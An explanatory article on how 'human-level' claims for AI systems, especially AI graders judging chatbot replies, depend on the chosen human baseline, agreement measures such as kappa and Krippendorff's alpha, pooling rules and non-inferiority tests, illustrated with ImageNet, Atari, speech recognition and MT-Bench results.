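# What "human-level" claims in AI alignment and evaluation papers

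## What a human-level claim compares

A human-level claim is a statement that an AI system performs as well as people on some task. Researchers have made such claims about systems that recognize images, play video games, transcribe speech and, more recently, judge the output of other AI systems. "Human-level" has no standard definition, so two papers can both report human-level performance but differ in which people they compare the system with, what they count as a right answer, and how close the system's performance must be to the human one.

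Suppose a company wants to know which of 100 replies from its chatbot are harmful. It hires a panel of five labelers, who each read every reply and mark it harmful or safe. It also has a language model, the AI grader, do the same job (many papers call this "LLM-as-a-judge"). The replies go out to users, and over the following months the company records which ones did harm. An engineer then announces that the grader is human-level.

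The engineer may mean that the grader agrees with individual labelers about as often as the labelers agree with each other (the labeler reading). Five labelers make ten pairs, and each pair will disagree on some of the 100 replies. If the grader disagrees with each labeler no more often than that, it could pass for a sixth labeler.

On the panel reading, the grader is human-level if it matches the panel's pooled judgment, typically at least as often as a single labeler does. The pooled judgment combines the panel's five answers into one by majority vote, an average or another rule.

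Under the outcome reading, the company scores both the people and the grader against outcomes, which are results that anyone can check without asking labelers what they think, such as whether a forecast came true or, here, whether a reply did harm. The grader is human-level if, according to the company's record of harm, it picked out the harmful replies as well as the people did.

The three readings can score the same grader differently. Suppose three labelers mark a reply harmful and two mark it safe. A grader that marks it safe earns some credit on the labeler reading, because it agrees with two of the five labelers, but none on the panel reading, because it disagrees with the majority. Suppose another reply recommends a plausible but wrong dose of a medicine, all five labelers mark it safe, and a user who follows it falls ill. A grader that flags this reply is right but disagrees with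 every labeler. A grader that marks it safe is wrong but gets full marks on both the labeler and panel readings.

### The parts of a claim

The interpretation of "human-level" determines what counts as a right answer. It leaves many other details unspecified, and each can change whether the claim holds.

| Part | Some choices in the chatbot case |
|---|---|
| The people | Five hired labelers, five doctors, a sample of users |
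| Their conditions | Time per reply, written guidelines, pay, access to a search engine |
| The rule that combines their answers | Majority vote, average, "harmful if anyone says so", no pooling |
| The reference answer | Another labeler's mark, the pooled judgment, the record of harm |
| The score | Share of matching marks, kappa, share of harmful replies caught |
| The rule for calling a match | At least the labelers' score, or short of it by no more than a fixed margin |
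| The conclusion | The grader may stand in for one labeler, for the panel, or for human review altogether |

The first two rows define the human baseline, which is the score people get on the same test and the score a model must reach. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a proposal for comparing AI systems with people across many abilities, proposes drawing that baseline from a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who would have the same instructions, answer format and tools as the AI. Few papers are that thorough, and many do not report how they obtained their baseline. In *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) list well-known comparisons that omit the number of people, how the researchers recruited them or how much they varied. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 benchmark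 reports from a widely used toolkit for testing models on images and text. Of these, 49 have a human baseline, and only one of those states a time limit for the people. Reporting standards now ask for such details. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), which covers chemical and biological tests, calls for the number of participants, their qualifications, their recruitment and the test conditions.

The rule for combining individual human results can vary even within one benchmark. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) point out in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* that the human score in SuperGLUE, a set of ten English-language tests, is a majority vote on most tasks and an average of individual scores on another. A majority vote usually cancels some individual mistakes, so it gives models a higher score to match than an average would, regardless of the task's difficulty.

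The reference answer is the answer a paper treats as correct when it scores people or models. It is often a label that an earlier group of people supplied, in which case it can be wrong.

### Agreement rate and kappa

The simplest score is the agreement rate, the share of items on which two judges give the same answer. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, describe a hypothetical case in which obstetricians classify 20 fetal heart recordings as normal or abnormal. Two of them agree that 6 are abnormal and 11 are normal. They differ on the remaining 3, so their agreement rate is 17 out of 20, or 85%.

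Some of that agreement would turn up by luck. One obstetrician calls 30% of the recordings abnormal and the other 45%. If each handed out labels at random at those rates, both would say "abnormal" on 0.30 × 0.45 = 13.5% of recordings and "normal" on 0.70 × 0.55 = 38.5%, which makes 52% agreement by chance. Kappa corrects for this. With p_o for the observed agreement rate and p_e for the rate expected by chance,

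κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.69.

A kappa of 1 means full agreement, 0 means agreement at chance level, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. Vanbelle and colleagues find it more intuitive to think about disagreement, and in those terms these two obstetricians disagree 0.31 times as often as they would by chance. The version used here is Cohen's kappa. Other versions define chance differently and give 0.70 and 0.68 on the same data. The gap is small here, but it is a reason to name the version.

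The correction matters most when one answer is rare, as harmful replies usually are. Suppose a labeler marks 10 of the 100 chatbot replies harmful, and a grader marks all 100 safe. They agree on 90% of the replies, a higher rate than the two obstetricians had, even though the grader flags none of the 10 harmful replies. Chance agreement is also 90% (0.10 × 0 + 0.90 × 1), so kappa is 0.

With more than two judges, "agreement" can mean that everyone agrees, that a majority agrees, or the average agreement over all pairs of judges, which Vanbelle and colleagues describe as the most common approach. If four labelers mark a reply harmful and one marks it safe, the panel disagrees if agreement must be unanimous and agrees if a majority is enough, while 6 of its 10 pairs agree. A claim that "humans agree 80% of the time" could rest on any of these definitions. Under all of them, agreement rate and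 kappa measure only whether judges give the same answers, so two labelers who miss the same problems will score very well.

### Early claims

Two prominent papers that appeared in February 2015 had "human-level" in their titles. One of them, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers: Surpassing Human-Level Performance on ImageNet Classification*, reported a neural network that sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. With five guesses per photograph, it missed the right category 4.94% of the time, compared with 5.1% for humans.

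The 5.1% human error rate comes from one person. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), this labeler practiced on 500 images and then labeled 1,500 test images. A second labeler practiced on only 100 and got 12.0% wrong on a smaller set. On the 204 images that both labeled, at least one of them was right on all but 2.4%. So the network did slightly better than the first labeler and much better than the second, but had about twice the error rate of the two combined. The combined figure overstates human accuracy because it assumes that someone always knows which labeler to believe. The standard error of the 5.1%, measured on 1,500 images, is about 0.6 of a percentage point, more than three times the network's lead over the first labeler.

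The other paper, *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, came from Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at Google DeepMind. Their agent learned to play 49 Atari video games from the pixels on the screen. The human was a professional games tester. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, a post about the work, gives the scale:

100 × (agent's score − random play) / (tester's score − random play).

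On this scale, random play scores 0% and the tester scores 100%. If random play earns 100 points in some game and the tester earns 1,100, an agent with 850 points scores 75%. The paper counted 75% or more as comparable to the tester, and the agent reached that level on 29 of the 49 games. The game determines the score, so no labeler has to judge the play, but the claim still depended on who the tester was and on the choice of 75% as the threshold.

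Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, replaced the tester's scores with human world records, which exist for 58 of the games they studied. If the tester's score counts as 100%, the median record is about 4,400%. Rainbow, a leading agent of the time, had a median of about 200% on the same scale and looked superhuman. When the records count as 100%, its median was 4.2%, and it beat the record in two games. Toromanoff and colleagues conclude that using the tester to claim superhuman play is misleading. Their own baseline is extremely high, because a world record is the best result anyone has registered, often after hours of play, while researchers commonly stopped the agents at 30 minutes. An agent at 4% of the record may still play better than most people who try the game.

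In *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) reported that a Microsoft system had matched professional transcribers on recorded phone calls. They used two standard test sets: Switchboard, in which strangers discuss an assigned topic, and CallHome, in which friends and relatives chat. Earlier papers had cited a human error rate of 4%, but Xiong and colleagues could trace that figure only to a "personal communication", so they measured human error themselves. To test professionals "going about their normal everyday business", they added the recordings to a commercial vendor's weekly workload without telling the transcribers that anything was special. One person transcribed the recordings and a second corrected the transcripts.

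Saon, Kurata and colleagues at IBM (2017) thought the resulting human error rate looked high, so they repeated the measurement in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*. Their transcription provider, Appen, chose three transcribers for the quality of their past work. Each first pass took 12 to 14 times the length of the recording, and a senior colleague then checked the result.

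| Share of words wrong | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's ordinary work (Xiong and colleagues) | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft system, revised figures of February 2017 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM system (Saon and colleagues) | 5.5% | 10.3% |
| Transcriber 1, after checking | 5.6% | 7.8% |
| Transcriber 2, after checking | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| Transcriber 3, after checking | 5.2% | 7.6% |

On CallHome, the careful transcribers made far fewer errors than both machines. The gap was smaller on Switchboard, where the IBM system made fewer errors than one transcriber and more than the other two. Saon and colleagues used the best transcriber as their standard and wrote that the system had not yet reached parity. They also noticed that 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers appear in the training data, some in several conversations.

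Microsoft fairly measured routine commercial transcription, and IBM fairly measured what selected people can do with time and a second person checking their work. Matching either result could be called "parity." In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) still find that human-level claims depend on the benchmark and the people sampled for it. They propose replacing the single human figure with scales based on the share of the world's population that would answer a given question correctly.

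### Why the wording matters for safety

Misjudging a human-level claim does little harm when the claim is about Atari, but it does more when people use the claim to decide that a model may grade, supervise or replace human work. Developers also use human judgments to train chatbots. Labelers compare two replies and pick the better one, a second model learns to predict their picks, and training pushes the chatbot toward replies that the second model scores highly. When a developer uses an AI grader instead of labelers, the grader's errors affect the chatbot's behavior.

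The right comparison for the company in the opening example depends on how it plans to use the grader. If the grader replaces one of the five labelers, the labeler reading is roughly the right test, since the other four can outvote it. If it replaces all five, the company needs at least the panel reading. If the grader alone decides which replies reach users, the company needs to know about outcomes, and agreement with labelers, however high, is indirect evidence of those. For example, a grader that matched the labelers perfectly would have let through the reply with the wrong dose.

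## Agreement with individual labelers

The most common argument for AI graders relies on the labeler reading. It holds that a grader that could pass for another labeler can take a person's place and do the work faster and for far less money. Because the argument doesn't require reference answers, it is attractive for questions that have no list of correct answers, such as which of two chatbot replies is better.

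The best-known evidence for the argument comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). The paper reported that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, agreed with people more than 80% of the time, "the same level of agreement between humans".

### The MT-Bench figures

MT-Bench has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, math and coding. Each question has one follow-up. Zheng and colleagues collected answers from six models, ranging from GPT-4 to the much weaker LLaMA-13B, and recruited 58 labelers, most of them graduate students. A labeler saw two answers without the models' names and picked the better one or called a tie. Each labeler judged at least 20 questions, which produced about 3,000 votes.

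GPT-4 judged the same pairs of answers. It tended to pick whichever answer came first, so the researchers ran it on each pair in both orders. They recorded a tie unless it picked the same answer both times. They then calculated how often GPT-4 and a randomly chosen labeler gave the same verdict, and how often two randomly chosen labelers did.

| | GPT-4 and a labeler | Two labelers | Difference in points (95% interval) |
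|---|---|---|---|
| First turn, without ties | 85% (859 votes) | 81% (479) | +4 (−0.2 to +8.2) |
| Second turn, without ties | 85% (864) | 82% (474) | +3 (−1.2 to +7.2) |
| First turn, with ties | 66% (1,343) | 63% (721) | +3 (−1.3 to +7.3) |
| Second turn, with ties | 66% (1,325) | 67% (707) | −1 (−5.3 to +3.3) |

An agreement rate p measured on n votes has a standard error of about √(p(1 − p)/n). On the first turn, excluding ties, this is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 859), or 1.2 points, for GPT-4 and 1.8 points for the labelers. The difference between the two rates then has a standard error of √(1.2² + 1.8²) ≈ 2.2 points. GPT-4's lead of 4 points is less than twice that, so chance could account for it. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the calculation treats the votes as independent even though the same labelers and questions recur.

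Zheng and colleagues emphasize the figures without ties, and these figures need the most care to interpret. Leaving out ties removes about a third of the votes, but different ones for each rate, so the two rates describe different sets of items. GPT-4's 85% includes only votes on comparisons where GPT-4 chose the same winner in both orders, which excludes the comparisons on which it contradicted itself. The labelers' 81% includes only pairs of votes in which both labelers chose a winner.

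The results for Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, show how much the treatment of ties can matter. In a separate test with pairs of very similar answers, Claude-v1 favored the first answer 75% of the time and gave a consistent verdict on only 24% of pairs. Yet when ties were excluded, it agreed with labelers on 85% of first-turn votes, as often as GPT-4 did. This made it human-level by that measure, because the labelers agreed with each other less often. When ties were included, it agreed on 54% of votes, well below the 63% agreement among labelers.

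Agreement also depends on the format of the task. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 score each answer separately on a scale of 1 to 10, then derived the winner from the two scores. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with labelers on 60% of first-turn votes and 59% of second-turn votes. The second-turn rate is 8 points below the human figure, and sampling error on these counts is only about 4 points either way.

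The labelers were also not fully independent of the grader. When a labeler's choice differed from GPT-4's, the website showed GPT-4's verdict with its explanation and asked whether it was reasonable. Labelers called it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. Even if the agreement rates use only the original choices, reading several of GPT-4's explanations may have led labelers to apply its standards to later questions.

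### From individuals to the majority

The 85% rate measures how often GPT-4 agrees with individual labelers. Zheng and colleagues take it to mean that GPT-4's judgments "closely align with the majority of humans", but whether that follows depends on how the labelers' disagreement is spread over the items.

Suppose first that labelers split in the same way on every item, with a share q choosing the more popular answer. Two labelers agree if both choose it or neither does, so

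q² + (1 − q)² = 0.81, which gives q ≈ 0.89.

A grader that follows the majority on a share g of the items agrees with a random labeler at the rate

gq + (1 − g)(1 − q) = 0.85, which gives g ≈ 0.94.

Under this assumption, the inference is well supported. GPT-4 agrees with the majority on 94% of items, while a single labeler does so on 89%.

The same arithmetic explains how a grader can agree with people more often than they agree with each other. Zheng and colleagues give the example of three labelers who vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs of labelers agrees, but a grader that votes A agrees with two of the three labelers. Lapses and individual tastes on both sides lower the agreement between two labelers. A grader that always picks the popular answer has neither, so with q at 0.89 it would agree with labelers 89% of the time. A rate above the human one is therefore weak evidence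 that the grader judges better than people do.

But labelers rarely split alike on every item. GPT-4's agreement with them rose from 70% when two models were close in quality to nearly 100% when one was far better, which suggests that disagreement is concentrated in the close contests. In that case the two averages no longer determine how often the grader follows the majority:

- Labelers may be unanimous on 59% of items and split 63 to 37 on the rest. Two labelers then agree 81% of the time, and a grader can reach 85% only by following the majority on every item.
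- Labelers may split 94 to 6 on 79% of items and almost evenly on the other 21%. Two labelers again agree 81% of the time. A grader can now reach 85% while going against every one of the slim majorities, so it follows the majority on only 79% of items.

These two cases are the extremes, and the published rates are compatible with a grader that follows the majority anywhere from 79% to 100% of the time. The low end is less damaging than it looks, because siding with 49% of people against 51% is not a serious mistake. But finding out how often a grader follows the majority requires measuring it directly, with enough labelers on each item to tell what the majority is.

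### Why a later reanalysis gives different figures

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) reanalyzed the MT-Bench votes in *Rating Roulette*, and their results seem to overturn the original finding. They report scores of 82.7% for the labelers and 67.1% for GPT-4.

The gap arises because Haldar and Hockenmaier keep the ties and compare each judge with the majority vote on an item instead of with another individual. Keeping the ties accounts for GPT-4's lower score. It would have lowered the human score too if the majority vote had not included the labelers' own votes.

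Of the 761 comparisons in the reanalysis, 599 have only two human votes, so each labeler automatically matches the majority when the two agree, and there is no majority when they disagree. Zheng and colleagues, who made the same comparison in an appendix, gave half credit for disagreements, which means a labeler in a pair scores at least one half on every item. Under that rule, the first-turn agreement rate of 63% gives a score of 0.63 + 0.37/2 = 81.5%, and the second-turn rate of 67% gives 83.5%. The appendix reports 81% and 83%. GPT-4 gets no such boost because its vote is not part of the majority, and it scores 67% and 68% there. Haldar and Hockenmaier's two figures are close to those in the appendix, which suggests that almost the whole gap between labelers and GPT-4 comes from scoring labelers partly against themselves.

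The other measure, Krippendorff's alpha, avoids this problem. It is related to kappa, works with any number of labelers, and can treat some disagreements as worse than others. Here, a tie against a win counts as a smaller disagreement than two opposite wins. Alpha is 0.478 among the labelers and 0.396 between GPT-4 and the labelers. GPT-4 falls somewhat short on this measure, but without a margin of error it is hard to say how much of the difference is real.

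Haldar and Hockenmaier mainly studied whether graders agree with themselves. They ran three open-weight models on MT-Bench three times each, with the same prompts and settings. The most consistent model, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of comparisons, so an agreement rate from a single run can depend on chance. On another benchmark, where the models had to spot factual errors in summaries, taking a majority over the three runs raised Qwen 3's accuracy slightly, from 79.4% to 80.6%. Nobody asked the human labelers for these benchmarks to judge the same items again, so it is unknown whether people are more consistent.

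### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Finding no statistically significant difference between GPT-4's 66% and the labelers' 67% would not show that the two are equal. An ordinary significance test starts from the assumption that there is no difference and rejects it only if the data strongly contradict it. With little data, that rarely happens, even when there is a real difference.

Suppose a study has 30 items. Two labelers agree on 24 of them (80%), and a grader agrees with a labeler on 20 (67%). If the two rates are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the grader's rate minus the labelers' rate runs from −35 to 9 percentage points. The difference is not statistically significant, although the grader may well be much worse. A researcher could make a nonsignificant result more likely by collecting fewer items.

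A non-inferiority test reverses the starting assumption. The researcher first sets a margin, the largest acceptable loss, and the null hypothesis is that the grader is worse by at least that much. The grader passes only if the lower end of the interval is above minus the margin. Collecting too few items therefore counts against the claim, because a small sample widens the interval. With a margin of 10 points, the grader in the 30-item study fails because its interval extends down to −35. GPT-4 would pass in all four rows of the MT-Bench table, where the lowest value is −5.3. With a margin of 5 points, it would pass in three.

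Researchers have to choose the margin, which is how much worse than a labeler a grader may be, because the test doesn't determine it. They have to choose it before seeing the results, since otherwise they could pick a margin that the grader already meets.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the labeler reading of "human-level" into a formal non-inferiority test. It uses a leave-one-out comparison, which removes one labeler from the panel and checks whether that labeler or the model better matches the rest. This avoids the flaw in the majority-vote figures above, where a labeler's own vote counts in their favor. Calderon and colleagues recommend at least three labelers and say that 50 to 100 items are usually enough. The test has six steps.

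1. Take out one labeler. On each item, score the model by the share of the remaining labelers who gave the same answer as the model, and score the excluded labeler in the same way. (For numerical ratings, the score depends on the distance from the others' ratings.)
2. Find the share of items on which the model scores at least as high as the labeler. This is the model's advantage probability, ρ_model. The labeler's, ρ_labeler, is the share on which the labeler scores at least as high as the model. Equal scores count for both, so the two can add up to more than 1.
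3. Choose the margin ε. The assumption to be refuted is that ρ_model ≤ ρ_labeler − ε.
4. Run a paired test. Give each item d = 1 if the labeler scored higher, −1 if the model did, and 0 if they were equal. With d̄ as the mean of these values, s as their standard deviation and n as the number of items, t = (d̄ − ε) / (s/√n). If t is far enough below zero, the model "wins" against that labeler.
5. Do this for every labeler and correct for the number of tests, since each additional test is another chance of a lucky win. Calderon and colleagues use the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which keeps the expected share of false wins among all wins at or below 5%. It allows for tests that depend on each other, as these do.
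6. Calculate the winning rate ω, the share of labelers against whom the model wins. If ω is at least 0.5, the model passes.

In the chatbot example, suppose that one of the five labelers matches the other four better than the grader does on 12 of the 100 replies, the grader does better on 8, and they tie on 80. Then ρ_labeler = 0.92, ρ_model = 0.88 and d̄ = 0.04, with a standard error of 0.045. With five labelers, the correction sets a cutoff of 0.0044 for the smallest p-value, rising to 0.022 for the largest. At ε = 0.1, t is −1.3 and the p-value is about 0.09, which is above every cutoff, so the grader does not win. At ε = 0.2, t is −3.6 and the p-value is below 0.001, so the grader wins. It passes if it also wins against two of the other four labelers.

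So the margin decided the result, as it often does. Calderon and colleagues tried a range of values on their own data. Below 0.05 the models they examined failed almost everywhere, and above 0.3 they passed almost everywhere. As a rule of thumb they suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained labelers and 0.1 for crowd workers. They reason that replacing experts saves more money, which justifies a larger loss in label quality. That makes sense for a research project with a fixed budget, but less so for safety labels, where developers are likely to hire experts because mistakes have serious consequences. Calderon and colleagues also list the consequences of mistakes as a factor in choosing a margin, and for safety labels these should probably outweigh the savings.

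They applied the test to ten datasets, using six models from 2024 or, where the items were images, the four that could process them.

| Dataset and task | Labelers | ε | Models that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAX: how two words are related | 8 crowd workers | 0.1 | 2 of 6 |
| LGBTeen: emotional support in replies to queer youth | 4 experts | 0.2 | 2 of 6 |
| MT-Bench: which conversation is better | 3 experts | 0.2 | 0 of 6 |
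| Framing: how articles present climate change | 4 trained | 0.15 | 5 of 6 |
| CEBaB-A: opinions in restaurant reviews | 10 crowd workers | 0.1 | 5 of 6 |
| SummEval: quality of summaries | 3 experts | 0.2 | 0 of 6 |
| 10K Prompts: quality of prompts | 13 trained | 0.15 | 2 of 6 |
| CEBaB-S: star ratings of restaurants | 10 crowd workers | 0.1 | 6 of 6 |
| Lesion: features of skin lesions in images | 6 trained | 0.15 | 2 of 4 |
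| KiloGram: descriptions of abstract shapes | 50 crowd workers | 0.1 | 1 of 4 |

These results are for prompts without worked examples. When the prompt included four examples, two models also passed on SummEval, in tests on smaller samples. No model passed on MT-Bench, the benchmark behind the original claim, even though all six were newer than the GPT-4 of 2023 and the margin was the most generous of the three. GPT-4o did best. On 77% of items, it matched the other labelers at least as well as the excluded labeler did, but ties make up much of a figure like this. The failure means that the data were too thin, or the models not good enough, to justify replacing labelers. The sample had only about 82 items per labeler and about two labels per item, so excluding one labeler usually left a single person to compare with. The result therefore doesn't prove that the models judge worse than people.

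A pass can also mislead, particularly when one answer is rare. Suppose five experts all agree on which 10 of the 100 chatbot replies are harmful, while the grader marks all 100 safe. Each expert does better than the grader on those 10 replies and ties with it on the other 90, so d̄ is 0.10, with a standard error of 0.03. At the recommended margin for experts, 0.2, t is −3.3. The grader therefore counts as winning against all five experts and passes with a perfect winning rate, even though it missed all 10 harmful replies.

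Calderon and colleagues found the same weakness in SummEval, where 89% of the majority ratings for factual consistency were the top score. A model that always gave the top score would pass. To correct for this, they weight each item by how rare its majority answer is. In the chatbot example, the 10 harmful replies then count as much as the 90 safe ones, d̄ rises to 0.5, and the grader fails. The weighted version is the better choice for safety labels because harmful items are nearly always the minority.

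### Testing without shared labelers

The alternative annotator test tracks labelers individually, so each of them must have judged a good number of the items. Many datasets do not meet this requirement, because crowd workers often stop after a few items and some datasets do not record who gave which label. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026) presents a version that does not require labelers' identities. Of the 20 datasets used in the paper, 11 do not meet the requirements of the earlier tests.

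The new test measures what happens to a panel's agreement when the model takes over one seat. It draws a random sample of items, with repeats allowed, and picks three human labels for each item. It then makes a copy of this panel in which the model's label replaces one of the three, and it calculates Krippendorff's alpha for both panels. If R_h is the alpha of the human panel and R_m that of the mixed one, the quantity of interest is

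(R_m − R_h) + 0.1 × (1 − R_h).

The second term is the margin, which allows disagreement to grow by a tenth. If the human panel has an alpha of 0.60, its disagreement is 0.40 and the margin is 0.04, so the mixed panel's alpha may fall to 0.56. Omar and colleagues repeat the draw 300 times. The model passes if the quantity is above zero in at least about 95% of the draws.

A 10% limit on the rise in the whole panel's disagreement allows disagreement between the model and a person to exceed that between two people by roughly 15%. This is because the panel's three labels form three pairs, and only two of them include the model.

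To choose the factor of 0.1, Omar and colleagues simulated labelers and models whose error rates they controlled. With 200 items, 98% of the models that made fewer errors than the labelers passed, and fewer than 5% of those that made more errors did. With 100 items, 88% of the better models passed. In settings where they could also run the alternative annotator test, the new test passed more of the better models when both tests passed the same share of worse ones. They attribute this to the new test using all labels at once instead of treating each labeler separately.

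The test is also one-sided, unlike some earlier proposals that test for equivalence. An equivalence test rejects a model that makes agreement clearly lower or clearly higher. Omar and colleagues argue that this is wrong for most replacement decisions, because a model should be welcome if it captures what labelers have in common more reliably than a typical labeler does. They offer an equivalence version for studies of the variety of human opinion.

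The tests on real data covered 18 models, including several from 2026, with about 300 items per dataset. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, they passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%). With the best of up to five prompting methods for each model, they passed in 95 (47%). The second result is somewhat inflated, because several attempts on the same items give a model several chances to pass by luck.

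Whether a model passed depended more on the task than on the model. Every model passed on the restaurant reviews of CEBaB, and none passed on datasets about persuasion, hate speech and loneliness. The clearest failure was on the loneliness labels, where the human panel had an alpha of 0.90 and the best mixed panel under step-by-step reasoning reached 0.61. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most successful model, passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompting method. A pass on one task is therefore poor evidence that the same model will pass on another.

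Omar and colleagues could check the test against known correct answers for one dataset, a set of small photographs called CIFAR-10H. The average labeler was right on 94% of the photographs. Nine combinations of model and prompting method were at least that accurate, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. This is good evidence that the test works where labelers are mostly right and make different mistakes. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that where most labelers make the same mistake, a model that repeats it will raise the panel's agreement and pass more easily.

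The other limit is the quality of the human panel. The margin grows with human disagreement, so a model has more room for error when the labelers barely agree. In the simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once the labelers' alpha fell below 0.1. Five of the real datasets have an alpha of 0.12 or less, including datasets of preferences between generated images, videos and voices. Omar and colleagues advise using the test only when the labelers' alpha is at least 0.2.

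Even above that threshold, a match with individual labelers can mean little. Suppose two labelers answer a yes-or-no question, both answers are equally common, and their kappa is 0.3, which means they agree on 65% of items. If the majority is the same size on every item, each labeler goes against it on about 23% of items. A grader can go against the majority just as often and still agree with labelers as often as they agree with each other.

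## Agreement with pooled human judgments

The panel reading of "human-level" compares a grader with people's pooled judgment instead of with individuals. Pooling can remove much of the disagreement between labelers, such as that caused by inattention, misread sentences and differences in strictness, so it usually gives a better reference answer than one person's label. But the same people can produce very different "human" scores depending on how a researcher combines their answers, and some of the disagreement that pooling removes is not error.

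### What a majority vote does

Suppose k labelers answer a yes-or-no question, with k an odd number. Each is right with probability p, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right whenever more than half of them are, so its accuracy is

P = Σ C(k, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from (k + 1)/2 to k,

where C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i labelers out of k. Take the five labelers in the chatbot example and let each be right on 80% of the replies:

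- All five are right with probability 0.8⁵ = 0.328.
- Exactly four are right with probability 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 = 0.410.
- Exactly three are right with probability 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 0.205.

These probabilities sum to 0.942, so the panel's majority is right on about 94 of the 100 replies, while a typical labeler is right on 80. A grader that is right on 87 would be more accurate than the typical labeler but less accurate than the majority.

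Pooling judgments improves accuracy only when labelers are right more often than not. If some kind of reply misleads most people and each labeler is right only 40% of the time, a majority vote of five is right 32% of the time, and a larger panel is right even less often.

It also requires the labelers to make mistakes independently. If they always err on the same replies, their majority is no more accurate than one labeler and stays at 80% however many the company hires. Labelers can share errors because they follow the same flawed guidelines, lack the same expertise or fall for the same confident tone. The wrong medicine dose that all five labelers marked safe is an example of a shared error.

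### The ceiling on a model's score

When labelers give ratings on a scale, researchers often average them. The Spearman–Brown formula, which comes from psychological testing, gives the reliability of such an average. If two labelers' ratings have a correlation of r (0 means no linear relation, 1 a perfect one), the average of k labelers has reliability

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

In the formula, each rating is the sum of a part common to all labelers and noise specific to one labeler. The common part accounts for a fraction r of the variance, and the noise accounts for the remaining 1 − r. Averaging k ratings leaves the common part unchanged and reduces the noise variance to (1 − r)/k. R is the fraction of the average's variance that comes from the common part.

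A model that reproduced the common part exactly would still not correlate perfectly with the panel, because some noise remains in the average. Its expected correlation is √R, which is the ceiling for any model that cannot predict these particular labelers' noise. A new labeler, who adds noise of their own, can expect √(r × R). With r = 0.5, the values are:

| Labelers in the panel | Reliability R | Ceiling for a model | New labeler |
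|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.69 |

A correlation of 0.65 is well above human level if the reference is one person's labels, and just at human level if it is the average of five people's labels. A researcher can raise a model's score by adding labelers to the panel, without changing the model. The comparison favors the model unless the human score comes from a panel of the same size.

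R measures how consistently another panel of the same kind would give the same ratings. The word "reliability" can mislead because a bias shared by all the labelers is part of the common component and therefore raises R.

### One grader against four people and their majority

*A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (Xu, Zeng and Zhao, November 2026) shows how much the choice of reference can matter for a single grader. The study compared eight conditions for the planning text that some image generators write before they draw, including no text, filler text, the generator's own reasoning and a correct description of the subject. An AI grader scored how well each image matched a reference description, from 0 (not at all) to 2 (clearly and correctly). As a check, four people scored 168 of the images without seeing the grader's scores. The kappas here are weighted so that a two-point difference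 counts four times as much as a one-point difference.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Two people (average over all pairs) | kappa 0.531 |
| Grader and each of the four people | kappa 0.532, 0.547, 0.565 and 0.581 |
| Grader and the majority of the four | kappa 0.729 |
| One person and the average of the other three | correlation 0.587 to 0.657 |
| Grader and the average of the four | correlation 0.698 |

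Xu and colleagues point out that the grader's kappa of 0.729 with the pooled judgments of four people is higher than the kappa between any two people. But pooling alone would widen the gap between these two kinds of kappa. The grader's lead nearly disappears when it is compared with each person separately. Its four kappas then average 0.556, against an average of 0.531 between people.

The correlations allow a fairer comparison on the panel reading, although the grader is compared with four people and each person with only three. The Spearman–Brown formula can correct for that. The middle of the human range is a correlation of 0.62 with three others, which implies a correlation of about 0.51 between two individual labelers. A labeler of that quality would reach about 0.64 with four others. The grader's 0.70 is only 0.06 higher, and with 168 images each correlation has a standard error of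 about 0.04. The data therefore support the conclusion that a fifth person would not make the measurement more reliable, but they don't show that the grader is clearly better than a person. The grader's correlation is also well below the ceiling of about 0.90 for a panel of four.

The choice of images also affects the results. Xu and colleagues drew seven images for every combination of condition and grader score, so scores of 0, 1 and 2 are equally common in the sample but may not be in the full set of 3,110. To estimate average scores for the full set, they weighted each image by how many images it represented. Without the weights, the estimate of the grader's bias would have been off by more than 0.38 points in one condition. The weighted results show that the grader scored 0.067 points lower than the average person, with no detectable difference in bias between conditions.

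This reweighting corrects the score levels but not the kappas. The kappa of 0.729 still describes a sample with an artificial mix of scores. Because kappa depends on that mix, the value for the full set could be higher or lower.

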